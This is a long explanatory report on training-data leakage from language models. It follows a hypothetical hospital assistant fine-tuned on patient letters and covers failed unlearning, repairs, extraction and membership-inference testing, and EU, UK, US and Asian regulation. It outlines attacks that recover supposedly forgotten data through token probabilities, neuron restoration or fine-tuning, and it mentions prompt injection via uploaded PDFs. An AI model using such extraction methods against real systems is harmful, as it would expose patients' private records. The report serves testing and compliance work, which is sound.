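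Tests that look beyond a model's replies suggest that unlearning often hides information rather than removing it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that scored 100% for forgetting because it gave nonsensical answers to questions about people's postcodes. The researchers then looked at the probabilities the model gave to possible postcode tokens and recovered 97% of the postcodes. Someone who stole the hospital's model could do the same, but someone using its chat window could not, because the window doesn't show those probabilities.

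Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found the same pattern in models that developers had tried to make forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the 23 public models did little better than chance on a multiple-choice test. But in 14 of them, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the original model had got right. In the models that scored best, unlearning had made some neurons (the network's small computing units) react 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity, and this noise disrupted the answer. Restoring a small group of neurons brought the answers back in some models.

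Further training can have a similar effect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that a round of fine-tuning did the most to weaken the unlearning methods that had looked best before it. Two methods had reduced one model's performance almost to chance, but fine-tuning reversed about 27 percentage points of that reduction.

Some of these results may overstate how much a model retains after unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that many tests put new information into the model, so researchers may be measuring what they have just taught it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that left models slower to relearn forgotten text than earlier methods did, though it still fell short of retraining without that text. However, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes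 that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the method, so current results can't certify that a model would resist them.

### Choosing a repair and testing it

| Repair | Time for the hospital | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for the leaked passages | Hours | Word-for-word copies through the hospital's own system | Near copies; theft of the weights; proof that the passage was in the data |
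| Unlearning | Hours to days | Most plain requests | Recovery by rephrasing, reading probabilities or further training |
| Fine-tuning again without the letters | Days | Anything the model learned from those letters | Leaks from other letters |
| Withdrawal | Minutes | All use through the hospital | Copies that someone has already taken |

The hospital should fine-tune again. It can start from the same public base model, so it avoids the months of pre-training that make unlearning attractive to large developers. Until the new model is ready, the hospital can run the base model or keep the assistant switched off. It should also clean the remaining letters more thoroughly, because removing only the leaked ones can expose others.

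If the leaked text came from the base model's pre-training data, the hospital has to filter the text or switch to another base model, because it can't retrain that one. The original developer might reasonably use unlearning and a filter as a stopgap until its next training run. A customer of a hosted chatbot can only report the leak, add its own filter or stop using the service.

Infobae reports that the cyberattack study suggests isolating dangerous data during training, so that nobody has to remove it later. The hospital could try something similar by using LoRA to train a separate set of added weights on the psychiatric letters. The engineers could then delete those weights after a leak.

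The retest starts with the exact request that caused the leak, then tries other wording, other languages and a search for near copies. If the hospital chose unlearning, the testers should also inspect the model's probabilities and fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated letters to see whether the text returns. For comparison, they need to run the same tests on a model that never trained on the leaked letters. The report should list the routes they tested, as *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* recommends for benchmarks. For example, the testers might write that the letter no longer comes out through the chat window in English or Polish, but that nobody has tested the weights.

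The engineers also have to find every copy of the old model, including backups and the contractor's laptop. They should delete all but one encrypted copy, and delete that too when the investigation ends.

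## What European Union law requires

Two EU laws set most of the duties for a system like the letter assistant. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers anyone who handles personal data. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems and models by risk. Its rule on confidentiality attacks covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. The AI Act does not change the GDPR's rules, so a system can fall under both. Banks and insurers also have their own law on security testing, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

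| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | Applies from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 25, 32 and 35 | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data | Build in protection, test security regularly, assess high risks in advance | May 2018 | Impact assessment, test results, breach records |
| AI Act, Article 15(5), uses listed in Annex III | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | Take measures against confidentiality attacks, where appropriate | 2 December 2027 | Technical documentation, signed test reports |
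| AI Act, Article 15(5), products covered by Annex I | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 | The same, usually with an outside body's check |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025 | Documented tests |
| DORA, Article 26 | Financial firms chosen by their supervisors | Run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years | January 2025 | Supervisor's attestation |

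Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses such a system. The hospital is both, because it fine-tuned the model and runs the assistant for its own staff.

### Does a model contain personal data?

The GDPR covers the 40,000 discharge letters, but regulators have disagreed about whether it also covers the weights of a model trained on such text. If the weights contain personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for keeping and using them, and it must secure them and answer patients who ask it to erase their data. Otherwise, the hospital could give a copy of the weights to a research partner without meeting any of these duties.

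In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, because the word fragments they hold and the numerical relations between them do not refer to a particular person. It added that an output matching the training data may be a coincidence, and that attacks which recover training data take disproportionate effort. On this view, the GDPR covers the training and the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but nobody can demand a change to the model itself.

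The argument about coincidence is weak, because testers can check for it with canaries and held-out letters. The argument about effort is stronger for a web page that a developer used once among trillions of tokens. Hayes and colleagues needed about 230,000 attempts to extract even the easiest such texts. The argument fails for models fine-tuned on small datasets, because some of these models reproduce most of their training passages within 20 attempts.

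Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, regulators must decide case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. According to CNIL, the opinion treats a model as anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that anyone could identify people from its parameters or extract their data through queries. A model built to produce information about people in its training set always contains personal data. The Board's example is a model tuned to imitate one person's voice.

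Neither the Board nor CNIL gives a number for "highly unlikely". Even if the hospital's testers extracted none of 3,000 randomly chosen letters, up to about 40 of the 40,000 could still leak, and the hospital could hardly call that risk insignificant for health records. An attacker with the model's weights could probably extract more. The hospital should therefore assume that the GDPR covers its model.

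The opinion also affects the choice of a base model. If a supplier trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, a regulator will consider whether the organisation using it carried out suitable checks beforehand, for instance on the source of the data and any ruling against the supplier. The hospital therefore has a second reason, besides the risk of hidden backdoors, to record where its base model came from.

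The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. The Court of Justice had taken a partly similar view that September, in a case about pseudonymised comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. Under the proposal, a research partner without access to patient records might not be subject to the GDPR, while the hospital that holds the records still would be.

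The proposal is not law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks can start once the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a news summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Until the two agree, a test plan has to use the existing definition.

### The proof CNIL expects

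A developer who claims that a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be able to prove it to a regulator. CNIL expects the documentation to include attack-test results in most cases, depending on its indicators of memorisation. It always requires these results for the separate claim that using a system built on a non-anonymous model falls outside the GDPR. That claim depends on filters and access limits that people will try to get around, so the stricter rule makes sense.

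The file should also contain:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary
- the data protection officer's opinion
- the protective measures for each source of training data, with web addresses where relevant
- the attacker scenarios behind those measures
- any theoretical analysis of how much the model could memorise
- the remaining risks, in the form the provider will give to customers.

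CNIL says testing may include membership inference, exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction attacks, as well as regurgitation tests for generative models. Regulators judge whether the tests were broad, frequent and good enough given the state of the art.

The law counts only the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. To identify these, CNIL considers what extra information a person could obtain, how much money and time they would need, and which techniques exist or are in development. A ward colleague already knows a patient's age and admission date, so that attacker needs no money or time to obtain them. The attack on ChatGPT that recovered thousands of training passages cost about $200, so it surely counts. An attack that needs thousands of specially trained models probably doesn't, at least until someone publishes a cheaper version. CNIL therefore tells providers to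 check regularly that their conclusion still holds.

A hospital needs all this proof to claim that the GDPR doesn't apply. If it accepts that the GDPR applies, it can skip the argument about anonymity, but it still has to test, because the regulation requires security measures and regular checks that they work.

Customers of a provider that makes such a claim should ask for the file. CNIL recommends that the provider share enough of it for users to verify that they are not processing personal data in the model. If the claim is wrong, the GDPR may also apply to the customers' use of the model.

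CNIL's sheet is guidance from one national regulator, and regulators elsewhere in the EU may ask providers different questions. But the sheet's list is a sensible default because it builds on the Board's opinion, which applies in every member state.

### Protection by design, security testing and impact assessment

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design. Organisations must choose suitable safeguards both when they decide how to process data and during the processing, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The timing matters for AI because, once a model is trained, removing duplicates from its training data or adding differential privacy requires retraining it. Whether the hospital included psychiatric letters or left them out, it should be able to show that it considered this choice before the first fine-tuning run.

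Article 32 of the GDPR requires security in proportion to the risk, including a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. It doesn't mention AI, prescribe a test method or set a testing interval. It can reasonably be read as requiring an attack test every year and another before patients get accounts.

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. It lists large-scale use of health data as one such case, so the hospital needs an assessment for its letters about 30,000 patients. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The threat table and the test results can supply most of the material on risks and measures. If a high risk remains after the measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult the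 regulator before it starts processing. The hospital must also review the assessment when the risk changes, as it will when patients can log in.

Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any of these articles. The maximum doubles for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles. Member states can exempt public bodies such as state hospitals from fines.

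### When a leak is a data breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of or access to personal data. A breach doesn't require an attacker. If a ward doctor's draft contains another patient's history, the hospital has probably disclosed that history without authorisation, even though the doctor works there. A successful extraction by authorised testers probably isn't a breach in itself, but it shows that ordinary users could have done the same, so the hospital has to search its logs.

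Article 33 gives the organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of the breach. Under the Board's guidelines, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that someone's data has been compromised. If the doctor reports the draft at 9 a.m. on Friday and the engineers match it to another patient's letter by 3 p.m., the hospital has until 3 p.m. on Monday, since weekends count. If calculating the extraction probability of all 40,000 letters takes longer, the hospital can notify the regulator with what it knows and send the rest later.

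The organisation can skip the notification only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which is hard to argue when a diagnosis has leaked. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the patients too. CNIL expects the provider to record what kind of data leaked, how it leaked and the consequences. Depending on how serious the incident is, CNIL may order the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

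The Commission's November 2025 proposal would relax this rule by requiring notification only for high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours. The Council's position would also replace a planned EU-wide reporting portal with an entry point in each country, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. For now, the hospital still has 72 hours to notify.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It also explicitly covers confidentiality attacks, even though these alter nothing. Where appropriate, a provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, as well as poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and flaws in the model.

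A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, ranking job applicants or sorting emergency patients. The second is to be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body has to assess that product. The letter assistant drafts text for a doctor to check, so it is probably not high-risk in either way. It could become a medical device if it began suggesting diagnoses or treatments, and answering patients' questions about their letters would bring it closer to being one.

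Systems on the Annex III list originally had to comply by August 2026, and those in Annex I products by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

According to the European Union's explanation of the change, a type of system that lawfully entered the market before that date can stay on sale under an exemption as long as its design doesn't change. A significant design change makes the provider fully subject to the rules. Moving to a larger base model would probably count. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on another year's letters would. A provider that relies on the exemption should write down why it thinks the design is the same.

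The Act's general rules on testing apply to membership-inference tests, although it doesn't prescribe one. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A provider who measures leakage and only then decides what is acceptable would break this rule. The technical documentation, which providers must keep for ten years, must include the cybersecurity measures and the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

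Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of patients' records could require both this report and a GDPR notification. Providers that fail to meet the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The draft standard for confidentiality attacks

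Article 15(5) is a single paragraph, so providers need a standard that specifies what is enough to comply. Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching part of the Act.

The planned standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing and published in draft in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises an AI system's confidentiality, for instance by "extracting, inferring, or reconstructing sensitive information related to training data". It also counts model parameters and system prompts as sensitive information. It lists model inversion, membership inference and model extraction as examples of confidentiality attacks, and a separate definition includes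 model theft.

The definition is unclear in places. One note limits confidentiality attacks to those that exploit a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, yet the definition of model theft includes copying a model through direct access. Taking the weights from a backup is therefore model theft but not obviously a confidentiality attack. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider that follows only this one might secure its chat window but leave its backups poorly protected.

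The definition of an attack covers only deliberate attempts, so it excludes accidental leaks, such as when a doctor receives another patient's history without asking for it. The GDPR does cover such leaks, and the Board's opinion applies to unintended output as well as deliberate extraction. A hospital that tested only for attacks could therefore meet the standard and still miss the kind of leak its staff are most likely to see.

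Clauses 5 to 9 of the draft follow the order of a threat analysis. The provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks matter. Clause 10 then deals with measures against each kind of attack. Clause 10.4, on confidentiality attacks, has one part for each of the five verbs in Article 15(5). The hospital could sort its own measures like this:

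| Part of clause 10.4 | Possible measure for the letter assistant |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Remove repeated medical histories; fine-tune with differential privacy |
| Detect | Search drafts for passages from other patients' letters; flag accounts that send many similar requests |
| Respond | Switch to the base model; keep the logs |
| Resolve | Fine-tune again without the leaked letters |
| Control | Limit requests per account; restrict the chat window to the current patient |

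The last two are easy to confuse. The draft defines a control as a measure to limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. A request limit, for example, does this without repairing the system.

Clause 11, on verification and testing, covers confidentiality testing, red teaming, acceptance criteria and the points in a system's life cycle that trigger a test. For the hospital, retraining the assistant and opening it to patients are obvious triggers. Confidentiality testing takes up about one page of the 55-page draft and acceptance criteria less, which leaves little room for detailed thresholds. Providers will probably still have to choose their own limit on leakage, and Article 9 requires them to do so in advance.

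If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets a provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This could help a small company that can't train 64 shadow models. Providers could also use it to excuse weak testing, so an outside reviewer should look closely at the justification. Following the draft does not guarantee protection against every possible attack.

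The standard, prEN 18282, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Germany's public consultation closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the national standards body. The standard's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

That date depends on a faster procedure than usual. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Under the new procedure, a draft approved in its consultation vote can be published without a second, formal vote, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025).

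A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. The Commission cited its first AI Act standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, at least two and a half months after publication. That standard covers quality management under Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's newsletter *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and gives no presumption about cybersecurity. If prEN 18282 is published in January 2027 and citation takes as long, providers could rely on it from about April 2027, eight months before the first deadline. Until then, the draft is useful mainly as a checklist, and it can also be applied to systems that aren't high-risk.

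### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Training the hospital's 8-billion-parameter base model almost certainly took far fewer.

Fine-tuning does not make the hospital the provider of a new general-purpose model either. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even five passes through the hospital's 20 million tokens would total 100 million tokens, about 0.01% of a trillion tokens of pre-training.

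Providers of the largest models must run and document adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks, and must protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. It has recently questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

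A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They should also consider other risks, including privacy. A chatbot that reveals phone numbers from its training data could therefore pass all the mandatory assessments. The security commitments mainly aim to prevent theft of the model's weights.

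The code treats reproduced training text mainly as a copyright problem. Signatories to its copyright chapter commit to technical safeguards that stop their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. The code sets no maximum extraction rate and no test, so two signatories could meet this commitment with very different levels of leakage. Providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union points out that it gives no presumption of conformity.

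A hospital can't rely on its supplier for the missing figures either. Article 53 requires providers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, but exempts most models published under an open licence, probably including the hospital's base model.

Since 2 December 2026, under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union mentions cleaning the training data as one such safeguard. It also says the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence for handling such material. Testers of image generators therefore need advice on their national law before they generate anything.

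### Penetration tests in finance

DORA applies to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. They must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to imitate them on live systems without the defenders' knowledge. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must always use external testers. Other firms can use their own testers under certain conditions but must use external ones for every third test.

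DORA doesn't mention training data. A threat-led test would include a bank's chatbot only if the chatbot supported an important function. It would show whether intruders could reach the model's weights, but not how many customer messages they could extract from them. To measure that, the bank needs a separate test on a copy of the weights. This test fits well in the yearly testing programme, which the bank already has to plan, staff and document.

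### Copyright in memorised text

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies under copyright law, that the exception for text and data mining does not cover them, and that OpenAI, not the user, is responsible for the output. OpenAI appealed, so the ruling was not final. It is in tension with the Hamburg view that a model stores no personal data, although the test in copyright law is whether the model contains the work, and the test in the GDPR is whether someone could identify a person. If higher courts agree with the ruling, a successful extraction test could be evidence of an infringement that began when the developer trained the model.

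## What other countries and sector regulators require

Few rules outside the EU require anyone to test whether their model leaks training data by attacking it. The documents that mention membership inference or model inversion are mostly guidance and voluntary standards. Binding rules more often require a penetration test, or an audit that covers one, without mentioning AI. The strictest requirements come from British research environments that hold health data. Some of them release a trained model only after it has passed simulated attacks.

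### What an ordinary penetration test misses

Suppose the hospital hires a security firm for its yearly penetration test and includes the letter assistant. The testers try weak passwords and stolen login sessions, look for outdated software, and check whether they can open another department's notes through the chat window. They also send the assistant 200 requests, which would probably reveal nothing even if one request in 1,000 reproduced a training letter. If a letter does appear, the testers may mistake it for invented text, because they have no copy of the 40,000 letters to compare it with.

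A clean report from this firm is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised its training letters. For better evidence, the hospital's contract has to give the testers access to the training letters and the held-out letters (or to canaries), and to the probabilities or the weights. It also has to set a number of queries per letter and a limit on acceptable leakage. The hospital still needs the ordinary test, since an extraction test on an isolated copy of the weights would not find, for example, a default password on the backup server.

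### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 voluntary principles. The government meant it to become the basis of an international standard, which ETSI, a European standards body, adopted as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. In January 2026 Wired-Gov, a British government news site, reported that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard.

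In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as in the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most of the provisions that matter for training data are recommendations:

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Analyse the threats to the system | Requirement |
| Include membership inference and model inversion in that analysis | Recommendation |
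| Test every model and system before release, and again before deployment | Requirement |
| Use independent testers who know this kind of AI system | Recommendation |
| Check that outputs don't let users reverse-engineer the training data | Recommendation |
| Repeat the security tests after a major update | Recommendation |

A developer could meet every requirement in EN 304 223 by testing its chatbot for hidden malicious instructions, without ever trying to extract a training record. Customers who are told that a product conforms to the standard should therefore ask which of its recommendations the developer followed.

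Some of the requirements would still help the hospital, which counts as both developer and system operator because it adapted the model and runs it. It must keep non-public training data inside its training and development environments, so the contractor could not keep the letters on an ordinary laptop. It must re-run evaluations on any released model it plans to use, rather than just accept the base model supplier's figures. If it offers the assistant to outside customers through a programming interface, it must also put controls on that interface, such as rate limits.

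The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for four kinds of organisation. A company with a chatbot app might widen its annual penetration test to cover the language-model threats in its threat analysis, such as malicious instructions in an uploaded PDF. A company that runs a language-model platform should also test for extraction attacks and memorised data. The platform is the better example for the letter assistant, because the hospital trained the assistant on patients' letters, even though it looks more like the chatbot app. The guide bases the scope of testing on the threat analysis, so if the analysis leaves out memorisation, the penetration test probably will too.

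### The Information Commissioner's guidance

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's binding duty to test security regularly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, names model inversion and membership inference in *Information security and integrity*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI systems. The ICO uses "model inversion" for an attack in which someone who already knows a few facts about a person in the training data learns more about them, which is closer to attribute inference. It defines membership inference in the usual way.

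The ICO recommends measures such as withholding confidence scores that users don't need, limiting how many queries each person can send, watching for long series of queries from one source, and restricting access to the model's internals. It also tells developers to weigh the benefit of explaining a model's decisions against the help this gives attackers. Its advice to avoid overfitting is sound but insufficient, as the GPT-2 case showed.

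The toolkit covers penetration testing separately, under general system security. It calls for both regular testing and protection against privacy attacks, but it doesn't call for testers to try those attacks. An organisation could therefore point to a request limit and a conventional penetration test and appear to meet the ICO's expectations. The ICO's broader guidance, *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, leaves the choice of measures to each organisation because the right ones depend on the risk. That flexibility is reasonable, but it leaves testers without a method or threshold.

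### Models that leave secure health-data environments

Trusted research environments are secure computer systems in which approved researchers can analyse confidential records without taking them away. Staff check each table or graph for personal details before it leaves. They can't check a trained model this way, because even a simple one is usually too large to read, and reading it wouldn't show whether it leaks personal details.

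DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the result of a project called GRAIMATTER, proposes a procedure for this check:

1. Before the project starts, the environment's staff and the organisation responsible for the data agree how much vulnerability is acceptable.
2. The staff set aside some records that the researchers never see.
3. After training, the staff check that the model is much smaller than its training data, and read the code for signs that someone has hidden records in the model on purpose.
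4. They run simulated attacks, using the records they set aside.
5. They refuse to release the model if the result is worse than the agreed threshold.

The first two steps prevent problems that the hospital would otherwise run into late, such as choosing a limit after seeing the results or finding that no comparable non-members are left. The third step works for small statistical models but not for the letter assistant. The assistant is about 16 gigabytes, 200 times larger than the text of its training letters, so its size does not show whether it has memorised any of them.

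Alternatively, the environment can keep the model on a server and let outsiders send it a limited number of queries. DARE UK recommends having an outside party test those limits. In its literature search, the project found no example of a data breach from a trained model, but argued for introducing controls before one occurred.

Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe SACRO-ML, software for such checks, in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. They wrote it partly because the ICO offered general advice but no practical tools. One part checks a model's settings before training. For example, if a researcher sets up a decision tree that can create a branch for a single patient, the software warns that the tree is likely to disclose that patient's data. The research environment sets the limits in a file that researchers can't edit.

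The other part attacks the finished model. It includes LiRA and a "worst-case" membership attack, which is trained on the model's outputs for records already labelled as members and non-members. An outsider would not normally have those labels. LiRA may still find exposed patients that the worst-case attack misses, because the worst-case attack uses only the model's outputs and, unlike LiRA, doesn't adjust for how difficult each record is. Smith and colleagues' view of the worst-case result as an upper bound on the risk is therefore too strong, and testers should run both attacks.

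For attribute inference, the software hides one fact in each record and guesses it from the model's confidence, or makes no guess if no value stands out. It then divides the share of training records it guessed correctly by the share of test records it guessed correctly. If the attack correctly fills in smoking status for 12% of training patients and 8% of test patients, the ratio is 1.5. Anything above 1 suggests a leak beyond what the model has learned about patients in general. With 100 patients in each group, however, the difference would be only four people and could easily be chance.

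According to its page on PyPI, the index of Python software, the package now also has a membership attack based on quantile regression, which estimates how high a non-member's score would normally be and doesn't require training shadow models. The attacks are for classification models, so the hospital would need other tools to test its assistant for extraction.

British trusted research environments have different rules on releasing trained models. Under the Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), staff use SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release a model, send it back for changes or refuse it. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* describes a risk assessment that Dementias Platform UK carries out before it considers releasing a model. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-running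 population studies, doesn't let any AI model leave, although it keeps this policy under review. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* also bars researchers from exporting trained models, but lets them export suitable test statistics and use a model inside the environment.

A ban is easy to enforce and protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it also prevents other hospitals from using the model and makes the results harder to reproduce. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course that sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be. Its framework has 28 statements, each setting out what someone in a particular role must, should or could do, and it includes adversarial testing before release. These rules are not laws,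 but researchers must accept them to get access to the data.

### United States

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on the sector and the state. Since March 2023, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to address cybersecurity in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's guidance recommends penetration testing and a report on the testers' independence and expertise and the tests' scope, duration, methods and findings. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model inversion and data leakage among the threats to consider. The FDA can question or refuse an application with weak security evidence, so its recommendations carry more weight than most voluntary guidance. Software that only drafts letters is probably not a medical device in the US either.

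A US hospital would be subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. Its existing security rule requires a risk analysis and periodic evaluations, but doesn't specifically require penetration tests. A proposed revision, published in January 2025, would require a penetration test at least every 12 months and a scan for known vulnerabilities at least every six months. In the accompanying explanation, the health department treats patient information in AI training data and models as protected if the hospital holds it, but the proposal doesn't require a test of what a model has memorised.

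HIPAA may no longer apply to records once 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates, have been removed. The hospital in the example could not rely on this because its software left a name in about 2% of the letters.

New York's cybersecurity rule requires banks, insurers and other firms supervised by the state's financial regulator to run a yearly penetration test from both inside and outside their systems. A qualified employee can carry it out. In an October 2024 letter, the regulator warned these firms that AI products can expose large amounts of confidential data, but said the letter created no new requirements. A firm could therefore pass its yearly test without anyone checking whether its chatbot has memorised customer messages.

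California's rules on cybersecurity audits took effect in January 2026. They apply to businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk, such as those that exceed a revenue threshold and handle sensitive data about at least 50,000 people. The audit assesses the company's security programme, including penetration testing where it applies. The auditor can be an employee but must be independent of the work under review. Businesses with more than $100 million in yearly revenue must certify their first audit by 1 April 2028, and smaller ones follow in 2029 and 2030.

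California is also unusual in having settled by statute whether AI systems can contain personal information, which European regulators still disagree about. Since January 2025, its privacy law has recognised that they can if they are capable of outputting it. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a company's security programme has to cover such a model, and ask for an extraction test to find out whether a model can output personal information. The audit rules don't name that test. Patient records covered by HIPAA are exempt, so this matters more to a shop or an app company than to a hospital.

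NIST's voluntary guidance is more specific. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 suggests red teaming to test whether a model outputs training samples and how exposed it is to membership inference. NIST has since begun work on a cybersecurity profile for AI and on "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so an overlay could eventually make advice about AI a condition for selling to the government.

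The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is not yet clear whether the auditors will test for leaked training data. Even if they do, the accord would not cover a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records.

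### Extraction as evidence in copyright suits

More than 100 pending lawsuits accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Most concern training on copyrighted works, but a growing number concern outputs that match those works. In November 2025, England's High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, the opposite of the conclusion in that month's Munich ruling against OpenAI. US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley and Feder Cooper expect them to find that a model contains a work only if the work is easy to extract.

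Under that test, the number of attempts, the length of the prompt and any steps taken to bypass safeguards would matter as much as the amount of text recovered. A company whose model recites a chapter after a one-sentence prompt would be in a weaker legal position than one whose model needs thousands of attempts. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these suits, and Cooper consider the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy.

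### The same assistant in Singapore, South Korea and China

Suppose the hospital were in one of these three countries and ran the letter assistant for staff in the first year and for patients in the second.

**Singapore**'s Personal Data Protection Act would require reasonable security for the letters. In October 2024, the country's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems, along with a companion guide that has an annex on technical testing and a list of tools. The hospital could use these to plan an extraction test, but no rule would require one. If a draft revealed a named patient's HIV diagnosis, the hospital would probably have to notify the regulator within three days of concluding that the breach was serious enough to report.

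**South Korea** has had a general AI law since 22 January 2026. Its stricter duties, such as a risk-management plan and human oversight, cover "high-impact" uses, which include medical devices. A program that drafts letters for a doctor to check is probably outside that group, though advising patients could bring it closer. The privacy regulator's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, published in December 2024, covers personal data that a model has memorised. Because health information counts as sensitive, a leak of even one patient's letter could require a report within 72 hours.

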